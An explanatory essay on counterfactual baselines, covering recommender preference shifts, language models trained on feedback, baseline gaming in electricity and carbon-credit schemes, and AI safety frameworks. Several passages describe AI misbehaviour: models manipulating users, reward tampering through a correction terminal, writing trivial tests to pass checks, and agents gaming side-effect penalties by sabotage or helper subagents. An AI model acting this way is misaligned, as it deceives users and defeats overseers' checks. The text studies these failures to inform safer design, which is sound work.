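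An incentive to control a variable can be an incentive to leave it unchanged. If a rant raised the later chance of clicking on rants only to 70%, the best plan would be to show cooking twice, which scores 1.2. The control incentive would remain, because a rant would reduce the user's interest in cooking and lower that plan's score to 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separate model of the original user, so no chain of arrows leads through the user's later tastes to the reward. The model must not learn from clicks that earlier posts influenced, because the reward would then depend on how those posts changed the user. One way to prevent this is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered only that post.

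### Scoring only some of an action's effects

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method has four steps:

1. Mark the delicate variable, here the user's tastes.
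2. Choose a default action or policy.
3. Work out how the delicate variable would develop under the default.
4. Score each action as if the delicate variable developed that way, but let everything else respond to the action.

If *Z* stands for the user's tastes, *a* for the action and *ā* for the default, an ordinary objective scores *U*(*a*, *Z* under *a*). The path-specific objective scores

*U*(*a*, *Z* under *ā*)

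Suppose the default is to show cooking videos, which leaves the user's tastes as they were:

| First video, second video | Actual clicks | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, cooking | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Cooking, rant | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| Rant, cooking | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Rant, rant | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

The best plan changes from two rants to two cooking videos. The score replaces part of the actual outcome with a counterfactual one that the agent cannot affect, as does the reward for an oracle whose answer nobody reads.

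The agent can still respond when the delicate variable changes for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent that plans as if the person will stay put takes the long route, unless the person falls into the river by accident, in which case it takes the short one.

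Estimating how tastes would develop under the default is hard. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a trusted policy. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how tastes usually change, or assume they stay the same. Over more than one step, experiments alone generally cannot identify the path-specific score, because no experiment can show someone a rant and then observe what they would click on with the tastes they would have had after a cooking video. The designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

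### Planning in a model that differs from the world

Another way to remove the incentive is to change the model the agent plans with. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) separates the learning world, where the agent acts and gathers data, from the planning world, a model the agent builds from those data. The designer deliberately makes the planning world wrong in one respect. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and takes that action in the real one.

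Holtman's main example is an agent whose reward function people can correct through a terminal. At first the function counts new paperclips. One action makes 10 paperclips, and another uses the terminal to install a function that awards 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points at every step.

An agent with an accurate model tampers, giving up 10 points now to get the enormous reward at the next step. In Holtman's planning world, today's reward function scores all future steps, regardless of what anyone types into the terminal. Tampering earns 0 points now and gains nothing later, so the agent makes paperclips. People can still correct the agent, because at each step it builds a new planning world that uses the reward function in the terminal at that time.

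A recommender could work the same way by planning as if the user's tastes will never change, then updating its model before the next visit. This is the same as holding tastes at their present value in a path-specific objective. Like a stepwise baseline for side effects, it treats any past change as part of the baseline.

### Influence without an incentive

An agent with no incentive to change someone's tastes may change them anyway. Suppose the user in the example starts with a 65% chance of clicking on rants instead of 40%, and everything else stays the same. With tastes held fixed, two rants score 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.3 and two cooking videos score 1.2. The system shows a rant because the user already likes rants slightly more, and the chance of clicking on the next one rises to 90%. The path-specific objective doesn't reward that rise or prevent it.

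Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Their example is a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They also point out that people's tastes may not be stable. If the content that most interests a user is also radicalising, a system can radicalise the user just by recommending well.

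Their own simulation had 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations much less accurate, and the three ways of setting the baseline worked about equally well. But none of them stopped the drift, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some.

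Removing a control incentive can also do harm, because the incentive may have been protecting the user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today but reduces users' trust in the site. Suppose a clickbait headline has a 70% chance of a click and an honest one has 60%, but after clickbait the chance of a click on anything falls to 30% at the next visit. A system that counts all clicks scores two honest headlines at 1.2, higher than clickbait on the first visit, which leads to a total of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. If the designer holds trust fixed, clickbait on both visits scores 1.4 and becomes the best plan.

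The designer could leave trust out of the delicate variables, so that the system still gains by keeping it. In their simulation, Farquhar and colleagues similarly protected users' preferences but let the system build loyalty through good service. They call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision.

Planning in a false model causes more problems when the model contains people. Holtman describes simulations in which the people in the planning world attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work. The agent could then prepare for a conflict that real people, whose terminal does work, have no reason to start. It might also take the terminal apart for scrap, because it values the metal but is indifferent to the terminal's signal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and providing cheaper scrap nearby.

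### Penalising the shift

If influence can occur without an incentive, a designer might measure the change in people's preferences and penalise it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They compare a user's actual preferences with two baselines, the user's initial preferences and natural preference change. Natural change ideally means how preferences would develop if the user could see and consider all the available content. Nobody can observe this, so they approximate it with the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that chooses at random.

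They estimate these preferences from records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. A neural network predicts a user's next preferences from the user's history. An assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices turns the prediction into a probability for each item, and training adjusts the network to predict the recorded choices. The designer can then simulate the user with a new recommender by repeatedly having the recommender select items, sampling the user's response and updating the predicted preferences.

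The penalised objective adds three scores for the items the user chooses:

engagement under actual preferences + engagement under initial preferences + engagement under natural preferences

The terms can have different weights, but the experiment weighted them equally. A recommender gains less from giving people a new taste if they would not otherwise have liked the same items. Unlike a path-specific objective, this objective still rewards engagement under the changed preferences, so some incentive to change them remains.

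The experiment used simulated users, because nobody can observe real preferences directly. The users started with similar preferences. At each step they moved towards preferences they expected would bring them more engagement, but they also gave weight to engagement under their current preferences. Users with certain preferences made more predictable choices, which gave a recommender a reason to move users towards those preferences. The table shows average totals for recommenders trained on these users. The short-sighted one maximised immediate engagement, and the other two planned ahead.

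| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty drove users towards one region, where they engaged with items that their former selves would have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term recommender, a loss that Carroll and colleagues (2022) describe as slight. The penalised recommender's better results in the last two rows are less impressive because it was trained on those measures.

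In practice a designer would have only a learned model of users, not their true preferences. A penalised recommender trained on the learned model did nearly as well with the simulated users as one trained with their true preferences, totalling 15.52 across the three measures instead of 16.05. But the model underestimated the damage done by the unpenalised long-term recommender, estimating engagement under natural preferences at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. It still correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher.

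The penalty measures whether items suit the user's baseline preferences, not how far the preferences have moved. It can therefore miss the side effect in the two-visit example. For the user who starts with a 40% chance of clicking on rants, the three terms add up as follows, if a random recommender shows a rant on the first visit half the time:

| Plan | Actual | Initial | Natural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
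| Cooking twice | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| Rants twice | 1.30 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 3.15 |

The penalised system shows cooking. For the user who starts at 65%, two rants score 1.55, 1.30 and 1.43 on the three measures, higher than cooking on each. So the system shows rants and the user's tastes shift, as they would under the path-specific objective. Penalising the change in tastes itself could prevent this, but it would also discourage the system from helping someone discover a new interest.

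### Which preferences should count?

Whether the system should prevent a change depends on which version of the person has the authority to judge it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) study this with a model in which a person's reward function can change over time. They assume that the designer knows every reward function the person might have and how the system's actions affect it. Even so, all eight of the objectives they compare have serious faults:

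| Whose preferences judge the result | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards changing them |
| The person's at each moment, one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait |
| The person's at the end | Gives earlier objections no weight |
| The person's at the start | Can lock the person in |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Can still lead to unwanted influence |
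| The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter their natural course | Often permits only inaction |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set the person could have, all of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob now rates this at −100, but as a believer he would rate each further exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by his preferences at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him has a positive total score by the third step. Scoring by his initial preferences prevents the conversion. But if Bob is already a believer when the system starts, the same objective rewards keeping him one, and converting him back if he ever changes his mind.

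A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that a system can change someone's preferences even when its score holds them fixed. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he tried it. Without the AI assistant he never tries, so both his initial preferences and his natural ones (those he would have without the assistant) favour poetry. An assistant that serves either set pushes him to become a poet and keeps him at it, although he then rates every step at −10. The assistant gets no reward for changing his preferences, but becoming a poet changes them anyway.

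The mathematics cannot determine which preferences are legitimate. If the example involved piano lessons, which a beginner hates and a pianist loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be identical, yet many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the same point about their examples. A similar problem arose in the dispute over harm, where the theft and the mercy killing had identical equations but deserved different verdicts.

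Their most cautious objective allows a system to change someone only if every version of the person finds the result at least as good as inaction. Bob's two selves disagree, so the system must leave him alone. The rule also gives inaction a special status, which is hard to justify for a tutor or therapy chatbot because people use them to change.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limiting a system's influence relative to a reference policy that suits the context. For an educational system, the reference might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. The proposal is theoretical, and someone must still decide what a good tutor does.

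Another approach is to judge influence by how it works instead of how far it moves someone from a baseline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and treats persuasion by reasons and evidence as more benign. A penalty on preference shifts can't separate the two, because an honest argument and a deceptive one may change someone's mind by the same amount.

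### Language models

Chatbots trained on users' reactions have the same problem as recommenders. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate them, even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable.

No tests of path-specific objectives or preference-shift penalties on language models appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applied path-specific objectives to deception, but only in two simple games. The more recent experiments on language models use related methods.

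In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) remove an agent's incentive to control what happens after its current step. Training rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer judges it will be later, but never for what actually happens later. They tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did much better on unseen, high-quality tests.

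MONA would not stop a chatbot from flattering a user, because flattery can earn approval in a single step. *MONA* acknowledges that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer who judges its current action.

*RLHS* (2025) studies chatbots that advise people on decisions such as what to buy. If users rate the advice immediately, a chatbot can earn a high rating by raising their expectations. The method therefore simulates what happens after the purchase before collecting the rating. This removes one reason to manipulate people by measuring the actual outcome better, without using a counterfactual baseline. It would not help if the chatbot had changed what the user wanted, because the user would then judge the purchase by the new preferences.

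The closest approach to a counterfactual baseline concerns a model's own answers rather than its users' preferences. *Resist and Update* (2026) compares a language model's answer under pressure from a user with the answer it would give in the same situation without the pressure. The method aims to keep pressure from changing the answer while still letting evidence change it. Models trained only to resist pressure learned to resist new forms of it, but almost stopped responding to evidence.

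Simulators that predict how users will respond have also improved since 2022, but developers can use them to increase engagement as well as to limit influence. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on feedback from a simulated user whose interests change with their history. Over ten rounds, the recommender received more simulated engagement than the systems it was compared with. Before releasing a recommender, a designer could use the same kind of simulator to estimate how it would change its users.

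## How baselines are gamed

A simulated user has no reason to distort the records from which a designer estimates a baseline. People and companies often do, because they are paid by the difference. Electricity grids, for example, pay large customers to use less when power is scarce, which is called demand response. The usual payment is

payment = price × (baseline − actual use)

The grid operator can't measure how much electricity a customer would have used without the payment, so it estimates this baseline from the customer's use on earlier days. Raising the baseline by one unit then earns the customer as much as cutting actual use by one unit.

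### Electricity that nobody saved

Suppose a factory uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a day. The factory pays $50 per MWh, and the grid operator pays it $50 for each MWh it cuts. The operator averages the factory's use over 7 days and uses the average as the baseline for the next 38 days.

| What the factory does | Daily use, first 7 days | Daily use, next 38 days | Payment from the grid | Change in electricity bill |
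|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | $0 | $0 |
| Cuts its use when paid to | 100 | 80 | $38,000 | −$38,000 |
| Raises its use beforehand | 120 | 100 | $38,000 | +$7,000 |

The second factory saves on its bill but loses whatever it would have made with the electricity. The third gains $31,000 without giving up any production. The grid pays it for 760 MWh of cuts that never happened and has to supply an extra 140 MWh.

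If there are *m* measuring days and *n* paid days, each extra unit of daily use in the measuring period earns the factory *n* times the grid's payment per unit and costs it *m* times the price of a unit of electricity. With 7 measuring days and 38 paid days, the extra use is profitable unless electricity costs more than 5.4 times what the grid pays for a cut of the same size.

The 7 and 38 come from a real case involving Linde, a company that distils oxygen and other gases from the air in Indiana. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) described the case in an *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024). The grid operator calculated Linde's baseline from certain days in the previous 45, leaving out days on which it had accepted Linde's offers to use less electricity. Linde worked out that a week of heavy use would set its baseline for the following 38 days.

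At first, Linde ran the plant hard for about a week without making offers, then ran it at a lower level for about six weeks while collecting payments for the difference. It had planned those levels in advance and did not change them when the grid accepted an offer. From 2020, it also ran some equipment solely to use more electricity, and vented the resulting gases into the air. Between 2017 and 2022, Linde made about $48.5 million from the programme, and the local utility, which handled the payments, made $7.7 million. Both agreed to repay the money, and Linde paid a $10.5 million penalty. They accepted FERC's account of the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

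FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, also inflated its baseline in 2007. The mill normally generated nearly all its own electricity. During the five days that set its baseline, it turned its generator down by 30 to 40 megawatts and bought the missing power from the grid, at a cost of $120,000. It then turned the generator back up and claimed the drop in its grid purchases as a saving. It offered this saving every working day at the lowest permitted price, so the grid operator nearly always accepted. Days with accepted offers did not update the baseline, so it stayed inflated. Over six months, consumers paid $3.3 million for cuts that never happened.

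The mill's managers had repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultant who designed it told them it was. The mill agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and repay its $2.8 million share, but it was bankrupt by then and settled both for about $3 million. A second Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, did not admit the allegations about its conduct in the same programme but agreed to a $5 million penalty in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016).

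The shortest measuring period was in Baltimore, where one available method compared a customer's electricity use during a grid emergency with its use in the hours just before. On 24 September 2010, the operator announced an emergency that would begin in two hours, and witnesses saw the lights come on at the Camden Yards baseball park, although the Orioles had no game there that day. According to another *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) from FERC, stadium staff testified that Enerwise, the company managing their participation, had told them to "turn on everything" before such events.

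Enerwise earned nothing from the lights because the operator noticed the extra use and calculated the stadium's baseline differently. Enerwise paid a $780,000 penalty and gave up $20,726 of profit, but that profit came from promising the output of an unreliable backup generator. Using the lights could still have made the emergency worse, since it raised demand just as the grid was running short.

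### Making a gas in order to destroy it

Under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects in developing countries earned credits for reducing greenhouse gases, and companies in richer countries bought the credits to meet their own targets. The largest sellers were factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22. Making it also produces HFC-23, a waste gas that the scheme treated as 11,700 times as powerful as carbon dioxide, so a factory earned about 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed.

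The baseline was the waste gas that the factory would otherwise have released, so a factory that made more waste could earn more credits by destroying it. The United Nations officials who wrote the rules foresaw this and set two caps, which the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001* describes. A factory could not earn credits on more HCFC-22, its product, than it made in its highest-output year between 2000 and 2004. It also could not earn credits on a ratio of waste to product above its lowest in those years or 3%, whichever was lower.

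The caps stopped factories from earning credits on unlimited waste, but factories still gained by producing up to the caps. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a rule-change request from the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (then called CDM Watch), examined the records of 19 projects. Most of the factories kept their waste ratio at or just above the cap, although it had varied much more before the scheme. One made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its production cap, shut down in April 2008, and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The panel counted twelve factories that stopped production when they reached the cap.

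The best evidence comes from two factories that had periods when they could earn no credits because they had used up the year's allowance. Both made much less waste in those periods. One averaged a waste ratio of 1.1%, although its lowest ratio between 2000 and 2004 had been 1.64%. Each tonne of HCFC-22 earned about 192 credits at the higher ratio and would have earned 129 at the lower one. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it. Two factories are a small sample, and the panel points out that the ratio also varies with the age of the catalyst and how hard a plant is running. But chance is unlikely to explain why so many factories ended up just above their own caps.

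*Physics Today*'s *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that, in a related scheme, at least two Russian plants produced more waste gas once they could earn credits, with no matching increase in their main product.

It is harder to say how much the scheme raised emissions overall. The panel notes that some factories also destroyed gas above their caps, for which they earned nothing, and that some of this gas would have escaped without the scheme.

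### Error, selection and intent

It can be hard to tell whether a baseline was inflated on purpose, as forest carbon credits show. Under REDD+ schemes, a project that protects a forest earns credits for the difference between how much forest would have been cleared without the project and how much was actually cleared. Developers usually predicted the first figure from an unprotected reference area.

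*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. Most of the projects had reduced deforestation, but together they had claimed 10.7 times as much as the evaluations could justify. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, which covered 52 projects in 12 countries, found support for 13.2% of the credits available for trading. It found a statistically significant reduction in deforestation in only a minority of project areas, though a small project can save some forest without the data being good enough to show it.

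Swinfield and colleagues trace the gap to the choice of reference areas and to the models, not to poor data on forest cover. According to Wood Central's *REDD+ Credits Oversold 11-Fold, but Four in Five Cut Deforestation*, developers chose reference forests that were more exposed to clearing than their own. They had a reason to do so, because a more catastrophic baseline lets a project claim more credits, as the researcher Thales West told Eos. However, a developer could also choose a badly matched forest by mistake, and we can't tell from the size of the gap whether the choice was deliberate.

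Baselines can also be too high without anyone inflating them. Suppose 100 forest owners would each lose 10 hectares without a project, and the baseline method predicts a loss of 5 hectares for half of them and 15 for the other half. The predictions are right on average. But if only the owners with high predictions join, which is called selective enrolment, the scheme credits them with saving 50 × 5 = 250 hectares even if they do nothing. The errors would cancel if all 100 owners had to take part and those with low predictions had to pay for losing more forest than predicted.

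A single participant can make the same selection over time. A steel mill that uses 80 MWh on half of all days and 120 MWh on the rest averages 100 MWh a day. If the grid pays the mill for using less than 100 and charges it nothing for using more, the mill is paid for an average of 10 MWh a day without changing anything. The formula counts any shortfall below the average and treats any excess as zero, so random variation can only increase the payment.

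Big River Steel, a mill in Arkansas, regularly offered the grid operator a reduction in its electricity use for the next day in case part of the mill stopped. It was paid when its use fell below the baseline during normal operations. According to FERC, the mill and its utility agreed in 2023 to return about $21 million, and the mill paid a $6 million penalty without admitting or denying a violation.

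These distinctions matter when choosing a remedy. Better data can reduce error, and compulsory participation can prevent selective enrolment, but neither would have stopped Linde from venting gas to raise its baseline. A high baseline also does not prove that the project itself was useless. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* quotes Julia Jones, one of Swinfield's co-authors, as saying that bad credits do not necessarily mean bad projects.

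### When the regulator knows the true baseline

In the cases so far, the party that sets the baseline lacked information. Calel (2011), in a comment also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that full information would not be enough. Suppose a developer can build a factory that emits 100 tonnes of greenhouse gas, or 10 tonnes with a filter. The factory would make $1,000 in profit, and the developer could make $1,500 from another business that emits 5 tonnes. The filter costs $200, and credits sell for $10 a tonne.

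Without credits, the developer chooses the other business. If the regulator awards credits for the 90 tonnes that the filter removes, the factory makes $1,000 + $900 − $200 = $1,700, so the developer builds it. Emissions rise from 5 tonnes to 10, even though the records show a saving of 90 tonnes.

The regulator knows this and announces that it will refuse the credits. But once the factory exists, emissions will be 100 tonnes if the regulator refuses the credits and 10 if it awards them. A regulator that cares about emissions will give in, and the developer can predict that. Calel argues that repeating the game doesn't help, because developers do best if they always build. The regulator needs a way to commit to refusal in advance, or it could pay for filters directly from a separate fund.

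### Agents that make inaction dangerous

The developer in Calel's example creates a danger and then earns credits for removing most of it. An AI agent penalized for side effects could do the same if its baseline is the outcome of doing nothing from now on.

Suppose a building is worth 100 points, and an agent would like to knock half of it down to make its task easier. The penalty counts only losses compared with doing nothing, and uses the inaction rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues with a discount factor of 0.9. Knocking down half the building straight away costs 50 points. Instead, the agent does the following:

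1. It leaves a boiler heating that will destroy the whole building in 30 steps. The disaster is far off, so the discounted penalty is only 100 × 0.9³⁰, or about 4 points.
2. It waits for 29 steps. Waiting is the same as doing nothing, so there is no penalty.
3. It knocks down the half of the building that contains the boiler. Doing nothing would now have destroyed everything at the next step, so the rollout values inaction at 10 points and the demolition at 50. There is no loss, and so no penalty.

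The agent's penalty is 4 points instead of 50. The careless driver in the earlier discussion of stepwise baselines got the same kind of reduction without planning it. A baseline of inaction since the start would prevent the trick, because the boiler would never have been on in that baseline. An absolute difference would also prevent it here, but only by penalizing the agent 40 points for saving half the building.

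The agent could get a similar result without sabotage. If people let the agent run a power station and forget how to run it themselves, its inaction would cause a disaster, and almost anything it does would look mild in comparison.

### Agents that build a helper

An agent can also keep its own measurements close to the baseline while something else acts on its behalf. In a series of 2020 posts, Stuart Armstrong argued that a penalty such as attainable utility, which measures how much the agent itself could achieve, can be gamed this way if the agent can build another agent, or subagent.

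Suppose an agent on a building site could score an average of 10 on its auxiliary goals. If it took control of all the cranes, it could score 30, so it would receive a penalty of 20. It could instead build a helper that takes the cranes, uses them for the agent's main task, and refuses to lend them to the agent. The agent could still score only 10 on its auxiliary goals, so the helper's control of the cranes adds no penalty. If the helper's work made the agent more powerful, the helper could hinder the agent until it could again score only 10.

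A stepwise baseline makes this easier. Once the helper exists, it carries on whether or not the agent acts, so its work appears in both the actual outcome and the baseline. Only building the helper might be penalized, and even then the penalty is small if the helper is designed from the start to leave the agent's own abilities unchanged.

One reply is to measure changes in the world instead of the agent's abilities, and to compare with inaction since the start. The helper's work would then count in full, but this brings back the incentive to offset and the difficulty of predicting a world in which the agent never acted. The argument also assumes that the agent can build a capable helper without incurring a large penalty, which depends on the environment.

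The boiler and helper examples are arguments, and none of the gridworld experiments described earlier tested them. In those experiments, the way a penalty was defined did lead trained agents to interfere, to offset and to disable an off-switch. The evidence that a capable planner will deliberately move its own baseline comes from companies such as Linde, which used the operator's published formula to work out the best length for a measuring period.

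### Baselines that many parties move together

Sometimes many parties together can move a baseline that none of them could move much alone. Some AI developers judge the danger of releasing a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a world that already contains other models, search engines and textbooks. This is reasonable, because withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can already download another that gives the same dangerous help.

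Developers have written such comparisons into their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a highly capable system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little risk. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set its thresholds by whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, which also depends on what else is available.

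Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer follows a rule that a release may add at most 1 point of risk to the existing total. After ten releases, the total may have risen by 10 points, although nobody has broken the rule. A limit of 5 points on the total would have stopped the sixth release.

A different problem arises when two developers release models at the same time. If either model alone would enable an attack, neither adds any risk given the other, so each developer can correctly say that withholding its own model would change nothing. Courts faced the same problem in the case of the two campfires, where either fire alone would have caused the damage.

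OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits the damage, because two companies that both followed it could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. But a company with no such rule could still lower the standard for everyone else, and the test of whether overall risk would increase uses a baseline that already includes that company's released model.

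### Remedies and what they cost

Fixing a baseline so that nobody can change it removes the incentive to inflate it. The HFC-23 caps came from records that predated the scheme, but they fixed only the maximum baseline. Below the cap, a factory's baseline was still the amount of waste gas it actually made. If the scheme had fixed the baseline at a number of tonnes, a factory would have earned just as much by never making the gas as by making and destroying it.

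The main reform under discussion was to fix the ratio of waste to product instead. Schneider proposed an ambitious benchmark for the baseline, and the panel's *Approaches for AM0001* considered 1.0%. A fixed ratio would have removed the reward for wasteful production but not for making more HCFC-22, since each tonne would still have earned 117 credits at 1%. CDM Watch (2011) argued that those credits could be worth more than the HCFC-22 cost to make, and asked for 0.2%, which would have earned about 23 credits per tonne.

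A fixed baseline also goes out of date. Carbon Market Watch found that the average waste ratio was falling, so caps based on 2000 to 2004 became more generous each year. A forest project with a fixed baseline would likewise earn credits if a new law reduced clearing nationwide.

A randomised control group keeps the baseline current. Suppose 2,000 households join a demand-response programme, and on each hot day the operator asks a random half of them to use less electricity. If the households it asks average 27 kilowatt-hours and the others average 30, the programme has saved 3 kilowatt-hours per household asked. A household that wastes 10 kilowatt-hours while in the control group raises the baseline by only 0.01 kilowatt-hours, because the baseline is an average over 1,000 households.

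One drawback is that half of the households save nothing on any given day. The operator also learns only the average saving, so it can't tell which households earned their payment, and each household has some incentive to leave the effort to the others. The method also needs many similar participants, so it can't be used for a single large one such as a paper mill.

When researchers cannot randomise, they can estimate the baseline afterwards from comparable cases. The synthetic control method, used in the study of 52 forest projects, builds a weighted mix of unprotected areas that resembles the project area before the project began, then compares the two afterwards. The project cannot choose the result in advance. Swinfield and colleagues think this kind of certification is necessary. They also consider it critical, but not sufficient, to have independent parties do the assessment and to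 restrict the choice of methods.

Developers would then have to protect a forest for years without knowing how many credits they would earn, which makes projects harder to finance. The comparison can also mislead if the project affects the areas it is compared with. If loggers leave a protected forest and clear a comparison forest next door instead, the project earns more credits even though it only displaced the clearing.

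Punishment leaves the formula unchanged and depends on detecting the gaming. Linde repaid $48.5 million and paid a $10.5 million penalty, for a total of $59 million. Ignoring legal costs and damage to its reputation, a company facing the same figures would expect to profit from the scheme if its chance of being caught were below 82%. Larger penalties lower that threshold. In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million they had received for an energy-efficiency project that FERC found did not reduce energy use.

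An absolute limit, such as a cap on a factory's total emissions or a rule that an AI agent may not start other agents, needs no baseline because it doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. But the limit applies even when obeying it leads to a worse outcome than breaking it. For example, the rule against starting other agents would also stop an AI agent from starting one to put out a fire.

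The European Union chose this kind of remedy for HFC-23. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) barred companies from using HFC-23 credits in the EU carbon market from 2013, apart from a short transition. This removed much of the reward for making the gas, but also for destroying it. The European Commission argued that the factories had already earned enough to pay for the destruction themselves, although its regulation could not require them to.
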